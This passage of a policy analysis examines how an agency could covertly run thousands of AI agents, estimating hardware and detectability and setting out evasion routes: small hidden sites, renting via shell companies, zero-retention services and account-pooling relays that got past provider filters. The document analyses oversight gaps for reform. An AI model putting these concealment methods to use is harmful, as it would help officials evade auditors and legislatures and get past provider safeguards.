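Forty GPUs is therefore still a reasonable estimate for 2026 if the agency has recent chips, even though its agents would use a newer model and work through much longer sessions than DeepSeek's users. With H200s running at the AgentPerf rate, the project would cost about $6.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which might be more than an agency head could hide.

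The agency could use less hardware if it accepted slower agents, and a covert project that runs unattended has little need for fast replies. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes, raising the speed of each stream from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the total output per GPU from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. GPUs could also serve other agents while one is idle. AgentPerf's simulated tools take about a second to respond, but real agents might wait hours for a person to approve the next step.

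A larger model would raise the minimum hardware needed. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on a single eight-GPU B200 server, so running even one agent would require more than one server. The agency could choose a smaller model, but weaker agents need repeated attempts and extra checking, which would use up some of the hardware saved.

### Converting GPUs to TPP

US export rules measure hardware by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H800 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, the same as an H100's. Forty H800s have a combined TPP of 633,280, about a twentieth of the 12 million threshold for a new US export control.

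Newer chips have higher TPP ratings. National Law Review gives about 36,000 for a B200 and 54,000 for a B300. At these ratings, the GB300, B300 and B200 options in the table total 1.9 to 3.2 million TPP. The 1,429 H200s total 22.6 million, although they would run no more agents than the other options.

TPP is a poor guide to the number of agents because it measures peak arithmetic, while producing output depends heavily on memory. A rule based on TPP would underestimate how many agents can run on chips like the H20, a weaker NVIDIA chip that is common in China. The H20 has about 15% of the H800's TPP, but LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens a second from each H20 server. That is about a quarter of the 22,300 in LMSYS's H100 test, though the H20 test used inputs twice as long.

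### What would reveal the site

Most published work on finding hidden data centres concerns international treaties under which inspectors look for sites large enough to train a leading model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well the proposed methods would work on smaller sites. The table combines its findings with the highest and lowest rates per GPU that older chips achieved in the tests above.

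| H100s | Power | Agents at about 50 per GPU | Agents at 1.4 per GPU | Signs visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 5,000 | 140 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 50,000 | 1,400 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 500,000 | 14,000 | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for the building's size |

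Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but it produces enough heat to need large water-cooled equipment. In the US, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building would look odd. Below about 5 MW, large water-cooled equipment is uneconomic, and operators use cooling units that are common on other buildings.

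Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that, the largest of them 3.2 MW. They caution that their 10,000-GPU figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Even so, the agency's forty GPUs would draw far less power than the 0.5 MW capacity of the smallest site in the test. At 1.3 kW each, the 1,429 H200s would draw about 1.9 MW, which is within the range of the sites the software missed.

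*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because GPUs give off so much heat. Imaging is less useful for finding a small site, because the heat leaves through the same kind of air-conditioning units that 43% of US commercial buildings have.

Electricity use is also hard to interpret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) compares one H100's 700 watts to the consumption of an average American home. The agency's forty chips would use about as much as forty homes, or about 75 homes if the rest of the server hardware is included. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 100 kW load would blend in among the millions of mid-size commercial customers. An auditor with access to the agency's own meter readings would have a better chance of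 noticing the chips, because AI servers running around the clock draw steady power, unlike most offices. But refrigeration and telephone equipment also draw steady power, as do the ordinary servers that a government agency probably already has.

Deliberate concealment makes larger sites harder to find as well. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a 100,000-GPU site on the seabed would be technically feasible, but that its construction could be detected through the few makers of suitable pressure vessels and the movements of cable-laying ships. The paper considers it easier to disguise a site as an ordinary industrial building. The agency would have little need for a disguise, since five servers could go into an existing server room.

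Anthropic said in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform, fifteen times as many as the agency head wants. At DeepSeek's 2025 rate, that many agents would need about 75 servers, or 600 GPUs, drawing around 0.8 MW. At AgentPerf's H200 rate, they would need more than 21,000 GPUs, which satellites would probably detect. Neither figure is an estimate of Anthropic's hardware, because its models and tasks differ from those in the tests. But with recent chips and an open-weight model, an organisation could probably run that many agents at a site that satellites would miss.

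The hardware for a given number of agents is also becoming easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for two years, the work that now takes 52 kW would take about 20 kW.

Purchase records are more promising than images for finding a site this small. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could track new AI chips from the factory onwards, whatever the size of the site where they end up, because so few companies make them. This would not cover chips already in circulation. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder could be traced too, but that would still leave around a million unaccounted for, far more than the forty the agency needs.

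Small sites are a problem for the treaty proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring of clusters with 16 or more H100s. At DeepSeek's rate, 16 H100s could run about 800 agents. The rule would cover the agency's cluster, but inspectors would have little chance of finding it from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work when developers spread AI over relatively small clusters.

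A domestic auditor can also demand the agency's accounts, which foreign inspectors usually cannot do. A $1.5 million order for AI servers would be easy to question if it appeared in those accounts. It would not appear if an outside company had bought the servers, or if the agency had rented them through an outside company.

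## Renting computing power through shell companies

A consulting company could rent five servers from a cloud host for ninety days and run the agency's 2,000 agents on them. The agency's accounts would show a payment for consultancy, and the host's would show a customer that pays on time. Both could be accurate. An auditor would have to compare the two to suspect that the agency had paid for AI hardware, and neither would give the auditor a reason to compare them.

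The company renting the computing power might be an ordinary contractor with other clients, or it might be a shell company, which does no real business and exists to hold assets or sign contracts for someone else. Policymakers and researchers have tried to identify who is behind such companies by requiring hosts to verify their customers' identities and by looking for signs in the computing work that separate rentals are connected.

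### What the host's records contain

A customer renting AI servers has to tell the host how many, what kind and for how long, so the host can reserve them. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports that cloud companies also keep the customer's name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, device identifiers and access times. To maintain their equipment, they measure the traffic between servers, the data going in and out, and electricity use. Some also record how heavily each chip's processor and memory are used. Cloud companies don't collect the customer's code or data, because that would violate the customer's privacy.

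For the consulting company, these records would show five servers working around the clock. At 21 tokens a second each, 2,000 agents produce 42,000 tokens a second. At roughly four bytes a token, that is 168 kilobytes a second, less than one high-definition video stream. The files the agents read would add to this traffic, but a host would have no reason to find the total odd.

The host would know the names of the company and the person who opened the account, but not which model was running or what the agents were doing with it. The host would learn the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, only if it asked and got a truthful answer.

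### Know-your-customer checks for cloud hosts

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that cloud hosts verify who their customers are, as banks have to. The US government would set a threshold of computing power, and hosts would verify customers above it, keep records and report those who seemed high-risk. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that it covered developers of the most advanced models but not other customers. Egan and Heim argued that rented computing power is easier to control than chips, because a host can limit how much each customer gets and cut off access at any time.

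That advantage applies to the agency's project too, because a host that discovered who its tenant was working for could switch the servers off. But a tenant with forty GPUs would fall far below a threshold meant for developers of the most advanced models, so the host would not have to investigate it.

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud hosts. American hosts would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. If the customer was a company, they would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. Hosts would also have had to report foreign customers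 who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

BIS had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports. The identity checks were based on a separate order from 2021, but BIS appears never to have finalised those either. The checks would have done little about an American agency using an American contractor, because the proposal applied to foreign customers.

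The proposal also raised privacy problems. A host can't tell which of its customers are foreign without checking all of them, so a rule aimed at foreign hackers could lead hosts to collect identity details from students, journalists and small businesses at home. Those details could then be stolen by criminals or demanded by governments. People with good reasons to rent a server anonymously, such as dissidents running websites, would lose their anonymity.

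A size threshold addresses much of this objection, since few dissidents rent hundreds of GPUs. As a further protection, Seferis and Fist suggest that hosts report large workloads under customer identifiers instead of legal names. That would work for a company that always rents as itself. But a shell company would get its own identifier, so the regulator would see an unfamiliar customer with no connection to the agency. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because it would cover many more ordinary customers and the shell company could still pass the check.

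### A front company and the ownership registers

In November 2025, the US Justice Department announced charges against four people accused of sending NVIDIA chips to China through a Florida company called Janford Realtor. Prosecutors said the company had never taken part in a property deal and alleged that it was a front for exporting 400 A100 GPUs between October 2024 and January 2025. They said investigators had stopped two further shipments of newer chips.

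The 400 GPUs were older than H100s, but there were ten times as many as the agency needs. According to prosecutors, one of the accused supplied the chips through his own company. If so, a rule requiring suppliers to check their customers would have relied on a supplier who was part of the scheme. The case concerns the purchase and export of chips, so it is only indirect evidence about rentals. Renting may well be easier to conceal, because nothing has to pass through customs.

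An honest supplier or host could look the company up in a register of beneficial owners, if one existed and included the company. The US Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. In the European Union, the Court of Justice struck down general public access to the registers in 2022, and a 2024 directive opens them to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. The UK's register is public, and in November 2025 the UK began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities.

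Export controls have a similar gap. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people that need a licence to receive certain American goods. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least half-owned, directly or indirectly, by listed ones, but it then suspended the change for a year (BIS, 2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a subsidiary is not restricted merely because a listed company owns it.

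Even a complete register would have a limited effect on the agency's project, because it shows who owns a company, and the auditor needs to know whom the company is working for. If a consultant is the sole owner of the consulting company, the register will correctly name the consultant and not mention the agency. Ownership data helps identify a shell company that belongs to the principal or the principal's relatives, but an auditor would need records of contracts and payments to link a willing contractor to the agency.

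### The November 2026 rule on remote access

US export policy towards China was the most ambitious attempt to make chip suppliers and hosts look beyond their direct customers. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they seemed free to rent them in data centres elsewhere. National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but many stayed in the region and served Chinese customers over the internet.

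BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Its main provision requires a licence to export advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, restricted companies with more than 12 million aggregate TPP of computing power.

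A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore company is therefore restricted if it is owned by a Cayman Islands holding company that is itself owned by a company in Shenzhen. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had already confirmed in May that this test had applied to direct exports of chips since November 2023.

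Several features make the rule harder to avoid than a simple limit on each customer:

- As WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the rule, the count covers the access that restricted companies as a group receive at a data centre. Two sister companies renting 400 H100s each at one site would therefore exceed the threshold together.
- Linked data centres count as one. These are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system, even if the only connection between them is digital.
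- Indirect access counts too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule covers an unrestricted customer that trains or provides models for a restricted company.
- A later change of use can require a licence. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold after it has received its chips, its owner or operator has to apply, even if somebody else imported the chips.

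The rule counts the computing power that a customer can use, whatever the customer does with it. It therefore covers running models as well as training them, unlike the training thresholds in the EU AI Act and the revoked US order. The only exception is commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

### What the seller has to find out

An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability. A chip seller can't easily avoid knowledge by not asking, because to show that it lacked knowledge, it must obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks. This includes whether people or companies in the restricted places directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. The seller must be able to give this information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer,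 the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects the parties to keep records of these checks.

A disclosure law could borrow this presumption. Companies often have little reason to ask questions whose answers might lose them a sale, but under the presumption, not asking could hurt them too. A second company would also hold information about the host's tenants, so the host couldn't erase all of it alone. BIS had already used customer checks in a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026. Under that rule's licence terms, chips sold to China had to go to buyers that would screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

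However, the presumption applies when a customer doesn't answer, and a shell company would answer. It could supply a registration certificate, a named director and a plausible description of its business. An exporter who checked these documents in good faith would probably not have the knowledge that triggers the rule, even if the documents hid the real customer. The rule also relies on ownership information that honest companies can't always verify, as the state of the registers shows.

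The rule's licence requirement depends on a company's headquarters or its ultimate parent company, while its checks cover ownership or control by any person in a restricted place. A Singapore company owned directly by an individual in China may have no parent company. The checks should reveal that owner, but it is less clear that the owner alone would make the company restricted. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement as covering companies that individuals in a restricted country own or control, which is broader than BIS's summary.

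### What the rule misses

The table applies the new control to some invented rentals, assuming that the exporter or operator knows the facts.

| Customer | Rental | Does the new control require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | 1,000 H100s at one site in Malaysia | Yes |
| The same subsidiary | 400 H100s at each of two linked sites | Yes |
| The same subsidiary | 700 H100s at one site in Malaysia | No, if no other restricted company uses the site |
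| The same subsidiary | 1,000 H100s in Texas | No |
| Independent company from an unlisted country, working for itself | Any number of H100s | No |
| The agency's consulting company | 40 H100s in any country | No |

The rule does not apply to chips in a US data centre, because they have not been exported. National Law Review bases this reading on the rule's text, which refers throughout to foreign data centres. The rule also does not cover companies from unlisted countries, unless they are serving a restricted company. These limits make some sense in an export control aimed at foreign adversaries, but in a disclosure law they would exclude many of the ministers, agency heads and executives it is meant to cover.

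The threshold is the most serious problem with using the rule as a model. It takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers, to exceed 12 million TPP. At DeepSeek's rate of about 400 streams per server, those servers could run about 38,000 agents, nineteen times as many as the agency needs. Even Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents might fit under the threshold.

It takes only 223 of the newer B300s to exceed the threshold, but at the rate in the AgentX benchmark, they could run about 10,700 agents, far more than the agency's 2,000. The agency would exceed the threshold only with inefficient hardware. At AgentPerf's rate for H200s, 758 chips could run only about 1,060 agents, so running 2,000 would take enough chips to exceed the threshold.

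WilmerHale calls the threshold of 12 million TPP notably low. It is low for exporters compared with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS never enforced that rule and has now rescinded it. For overseers, the threshold may be low if they want to detect the training of a leading model, but it is very high if they want to detect a covert project of clerical and analytical work.

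An older control covers some smaller rentals. BIS maintains that since 2023 a licence has been necessary when a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The subsidiary with 700 H100s would therefore need a licence at a site with 1,200 of them, but not at one with 2,000. Many companies had thought renting was legal, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

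The new control may also be open to legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its export regulations, because nothing was shipped to the user. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access through cloud services. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without it. BIS (2026) announced the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. If a court struck down the new control, it would remove the main attempt to make suppliers check who rents the chips, though the restrictions on exporting them would probably survive.

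### Detecting a divided training run

Identity checks fail if the tenant has a good enough cover story. Seferis and Fist look for evidence in the computing work instead. They focus on structuring, in which a developer divides or disguises a large training run so that no part of it reaches a legal reporting threshold.

A developer could run the training in stages, each short enough to stay below the threshold, and pass the partly trained model from one stage to the next. It could train many copies at once on different accounts or with different hosts, regularly sharing training updates between them. Or it could disguise the work, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that training looked like a model serving customers. A developer might also combine these methods.

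Seferis and Fist make five assumptions about the setting:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a leading model.
2. These companies can measure each workload's computing, network traffic and energy without reading its contents.
3. They verify who their customers are.
4. They share information about large workloads with each other or with a regulator.
5. The developer wants to finish within about eighteen months, because a model that took three years or more would be out of date.

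The fourth assumption is only partly met, and Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political, because several governments would have to cooperate.

In the method's first step, the host checks each workload against set limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between servers. A workload that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. Where the law requires reports above 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a total-operations limit of 10²⁴, so that the host would still notice a piece one-hundredth the size of a reportable run.

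The host then adds up a customer's potential training workloads that ran one after another, along with any that ran at the same time and exchanged enough data to be parts of one run. An inspector looks at the customer more closely if the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within three or four years.

The parallel case works because training usually creates traffic that is hard to hide. Each copy of the model learns from different data, and after every step the copies exchange updates about as large as the model itself. Disguising the workload doesn't help much either, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the computing that the training needs.

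Seferis and Fist say that their method fails when the parts of a training run hardly communicate with each other. Researchers had reduced this communication about 500-fold, but only for small models on four servers. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave detectable traffic for a leading model. They also acknowledge that their method would not stop someone from removing an open-weight model's safeguards, which takes very little computing power.

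They infer from the five assumptions that detection is probably feasible, but they did not test the method on real cloud workloads. They say that the published datasets of such workloads do not represent the training of leading models. The method also requires the host to know who its customers are. If two shell companies each ran one stage of a training run, the host would add the stages together only if it knew that the companies were connected. The method therefore depends on identity checks and is affected by their weaknesses.

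### Why inference is harder to piece together

Running a model, unlike training one, doesn't require its copies to exchange updates. If the model fits in one server's memory, that server can hold a complete copy and handle its share of the agents without contacting any other server. If the agency's project ran on servers rented by five companies, the hosts might record no traffic between one company's servers and another's.

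The agents might still need to share results, but only as text. At four bytes a token, the project's 327 billion tokens of output would be about 1.3 terabytes. In the usual form of training, each copy of a 671-billion-parameter model, the size DeepSeek was serving in 2025, would produce about that much data in a single update at two bytes a parameter, and a training run makes many thousands of updates. The agency's project would therefore never reach a threshold that separates connected training runs from unconnected ones, even if every agent sent all its output to another server.

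The project is also small. Forty H100s running at their theoretical maximum for ninety days could perform about 6.2 × 10²³ operations, which is below even the 10²⁴ limit that Seferis and Fist suggest for a piece of a training run. The chips' combined speed would be about a tenth of that needed to train a leading model in four years. Fast connections between the servers might still lead the host to label the work as potential training, but the totals would be too low to prompt an inspection.

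A regulator could lower the limits, but it could then no longer assume there were only a few large hosts, because many more companies can rent out five servers than can host the training of a leading model. Seferis and Fist accept frequent false alarms because so few companies can afford such training, but many hospitals, banks and software companies might rent five servers to run a model. Investigating them all would invade the privacy of many customers and probably uncover very few covert government projects.

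The time limit doesn't apply to the agency either. A developer who has to train slowly gets nothing useful until training ends, and by then the model is outdated, but the agency's agents produce finished letters and dossiers from the first day. With half as many agents, the agency could do the same work in 180 days, and each server would look like a smaller customer.

Part of the method still applies. The agency can't hide the computing that its agents need by adding other activity, so a host can work out the minimum amount of computing a tenant did. Large or inefficient projects would also exceed the limits. At AgentPerf's rate, the agency would need 1,429 H200s, which together are about three times as fast as the limit on speed allows. But an inspector looking for training would then find inference, and would have no reason to continue under a law that covers only training.

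Hosts would have to link separate inference rentals through customer details such as shared payment sources, internet addresses, devices or owners. Some of this information already exists, but each host has only its own part, and Seferis and Fist propose sharing information only about large workloads. A careful principal could also use contractors who have nothing in common except their client.

An auditor would do better to start with the agency, get a list of its contractors, and ask hosts which of those contractors had rented GPUs during the ninety days. Hosts could answer accurately from their ordinary billing records, and an invoice for five AI servers would be hard to explain as consultancy. But the auditor would need the legal power to question both the contractors and the hosts.

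## Reaching hosted models through intermediaries

The strongest models are closed, so an agency that wants one for its 2,000 agents has to send requests to machines someone else runs. It could buy access through a cloud company, a reseller or a stranger with a pool of accounts instead of directly from the model's provider, and it doesn't have to use its own name.

Suppose one of the agents sends a journalist's articles to a model and asks who the journalist's sources might be. The request contains the text and a credential that identifies the account to bill. If the agency buys access directly, the provider knows the agency's name and can read the text. If an intermediary handles the request, the name and the text, both of which an auditor would need, may end up with different companies.

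### Cloud marketplaces and aggregators

Cloud companies sell access to other companies' closed models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service. The agency's account would be with AWS, which would bill it for the agents' work. A setting would determine whether Anthropic could read the request about the journalist. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which AWS neither stores requests and replies nor shares them with the model's developer. In another mode, which AWS requires for certain models, it stores them and shares them with the developer.

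An auditor who asked Anthropic about the agency might therefore find nothing, even though AWS had a complete billing history. This is a small obstacle, because there are only a few large cloud companies and the agency's accounts would show payments to one of them. Those payments could be for anything from email storage to AI, but an itemised bill would list the models.

An aggregator sells access to many providers' models through a single account. Qian (2026), who studied how Chinese developers reach American models, describes lawful aggregators as charging standard rates under open agreements with providers. The provider may see only the aggregator's account, but the aggregator knows its customer and can read the requests it forwards.

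These arrangements can also form a chain. The agency might hire an IT contractor that has an account with an aggregator, which buys from a cloud company. Each company knows only the ones it deals with directly. An auditor starting from the provider's records would have to question all three to find the agency's name, and the search would fail if any of them had no records. As with rented servers, it would be quicker to start from the agency's own invoices.

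### Zero retention and confidential computing

Under a zero-retention contract, the company running the model deletes the text once it has sent the reply. Some organisations forbid all their accounts from using models that retain data, and InfoQ (2026) describes a way to enforce this on Bedrock.

In June 2026 Anthropic said that for its newest models, beginning with Claude Fable 5, it would not offer zero retention and would keep all requests and replies for at least thirty days, including those sent through cloud companies. It dropped this requirement in September after complaints from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The replacement policy, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from the autumn, stores the data in cloud storage that the customer controls entirely. In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible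 customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention.

This protects a hospital's patient records better than trusting Anthropic with them, but it weakens a disclosure law because the agency head would control the storage holding the full text of the project. If the agency could alter or delete the files, they would be no more reliable than a log it kept itself.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case where zero retention helped people hide. In May 2026 one of the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't sell it. The platform sent their work through a zero-retention service, so Anthropic had no stored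 text to read. It seems to have learned much of what it did from the platform's developers, who also used Claude through ordinary accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through companies with zero-retention contracts.

Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders can't check this account. But the account is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest in offering zero retention.

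Confidential computing protects data more strongly than a promise to delete it. The chip keeps the data encrypted in memory and holds the key, so even the company that owns the machine can't read it. The customer's software first gets a signed statement from the chip identifying the program it is running, a process called attestation. The software then encrypts the request so only that program can decrypt it. Apple has run a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. The operator still knows when requests arrive and how large they are, but it couldn't show an auditor the text even under a court order.

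### What a regulator could still obtain

A company that stores none of its customers' text still has to bill them, so it needs a name, a payment method and a count of tokens for each model. At the speed assumed earlier for DeepSeek's model, 2,000 agents would produce about 3.6 billion tokens a day. A regulator who saw ninety days of these bills would know that the agency had run a very large project around the clock, and could ask what it was for. An agency head who had denied using AI would have to explain the bills.

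The regulator could also ask for safety flags. A filter can record the time, the account and the suspected kind of abuse even if nobody stores the text. Confidential computing allows this too, if the program inside the protected memory includes the filter and reports its results. But providers build these filters to catch weapons research, hacking and similar abuse, so a request to summarise a journalist's articles would probably not be flagged.

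| Arrangement | Who knows the customer | Who can read the text | What an overseer could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase | Provider | Provider | Name, volume, flags and recent text |
| Cloud marketplace | Cloud company | Cloud company, and the provider if they share data | Name and volume, plus any text they kept |
| Aggregator | Aggregator | Aggregator and provider | Name from the aggregator, text from either if they kept it |
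| Zero retention | Whoever sells the access | Nobody, once the reply is sent | Name, volume and flags |
| Confidential computing | Whoever sells the access | Only the customer | Name, volume, and flags if the program reports them |
| Relay | At most, the relay's operator | Relay's operator and provider | Text and volume under somebody else's name |

All of these arrangements except the relay leave the customer's name with a company that must answer lawful demands. A law that depends on the volume of use could work with any of those, but under zero retention or confidential computing, a law that depends on purpose would have to require the agency itself to state its purpose.

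### Relays

A relay is an unauthorised intermediary that pools accounts and forwards other people's requests through them. If the agency used one, its agent would send the request about the journalist to the relay, which would forward it to the provider through one of the pooled accounts. The provider would receive the full text, but under the name of someone unconnected to the agency.

Most relay customers are not hiding a project. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China. Qian found that relays sell access to Claude there for as little as a tenth of the official price, to customers including professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Her account rests partly on informal conversations, but a more systematic study, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is consistent with it. The study identified 17 relays that researchers had used in 187 academic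 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. It began with papers from two large conferences, where 21 of the 92 projects that used language models over the internet had used a relay.

*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single company could shut down the trade. Longer scanning would also have found more relays, so the higher count doesn't show that their number grew eightfold. Neither figure measures how many people run or use relays.

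The researchers also looked at traffic to one group of 304 relays in the US. Over eight days in August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong sent the relays about 14 terabytes of data and received more than 7 terabytes back. The agency's agents would produce about 116 gigabytes of plain text in that time, less than 2% of what those addresses received. The agents' actual traffic would be much larger because of the formatting around each reply. Team Cymru could see who connected to the relays and how much data they exchanged, but it couldn't read the requests or replies to tell what people were using the models for.

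### The distillation campaigns

The best-documented large users of relays are AI companies that wanted training data for distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Companies commonly and legitimately distil their own models, but Anthropic and other American providers forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. It claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also described a relay network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, some directly with Anthropic and others through cloud companies. The network mixed the distillation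 requests with requests from unrelated customers.

On these figures, each account averaged about 700 exchanges, which would not look odd for an ordinary programmer. Anthropic says many of the requests also looked harmless one at a time. Tens of thousands of similar requests, sent from hundreds of accounts and aimed at the same few abilities, revealed the campaigns. Anthropic identified the companies by comparing internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

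In September Anthropic reported a much larger campaign. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses, has campaigned for export controls against China, and has not released the underlying records. The US government has made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April described large distillation campaigns. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies alleged that the companies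 had obtained billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that China rejected the claims. The advisory adds some weight to Anthropic's account, but it may not be independent evidence, because the agencies may have relied on the providers' own logs.

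If Anthropic's account is accurate, a relay doesn't reliably hide a very large customer, and the agency would be one. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, its 2,000 agents would make about 3.6 million exchanges a day, more than Alibaba made at its peak. At Alibaba's rate of about 860 exchanges per account, the agency would need about 4,200 accounts. It might still be harder to identify than Alibaba, because casework and letters vary more than requests for training data. But a provider looking for large groups of connected accounts would have a good chance of noticing it.

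A smaller project would be much safer from detection. Twenty agents would make about 36,000 exchanges a day and need only 42 of the accounts in a network of 20,000. Anthropic would have to pick out their requests from everyone else's. It has done this at least once, on a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had used Claude to draft an entire grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour.

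### Who ends up with the text

Although the provider can't see past the relay, Qian notes that full requests, replies and tool calls pass through the relay operator's server, where the operator can read them. Some Chinese developers told her that relays made their real profit by selling logs of this traffic, though she could not verify how common this was. Anthropic's September report claims that relay operators often save exchanges without their customers' knowledge, and that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts it had bought. It also claims that MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company, probably to collect such transcripts.

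China's Ministry of State Security warned relay users about weak encryption, swapped models and retained data, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that the ministry also advised developers to use authorised platforms instead.

A relay would therefore be a reckless way for the agency head to keep a secret. The legislature might not learn about the files on journalists, but a stranger would have copies and might sell them to a foreign company. Only someone who feared domestic overseers far more than foreign governments would accept that risk.

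Overseers would gain little from a relay operator's copies unless the copies leaked, because a court can't order an operator to hand over records if nobody knows who or where the operator is. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 relays they identified. Only one relay had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

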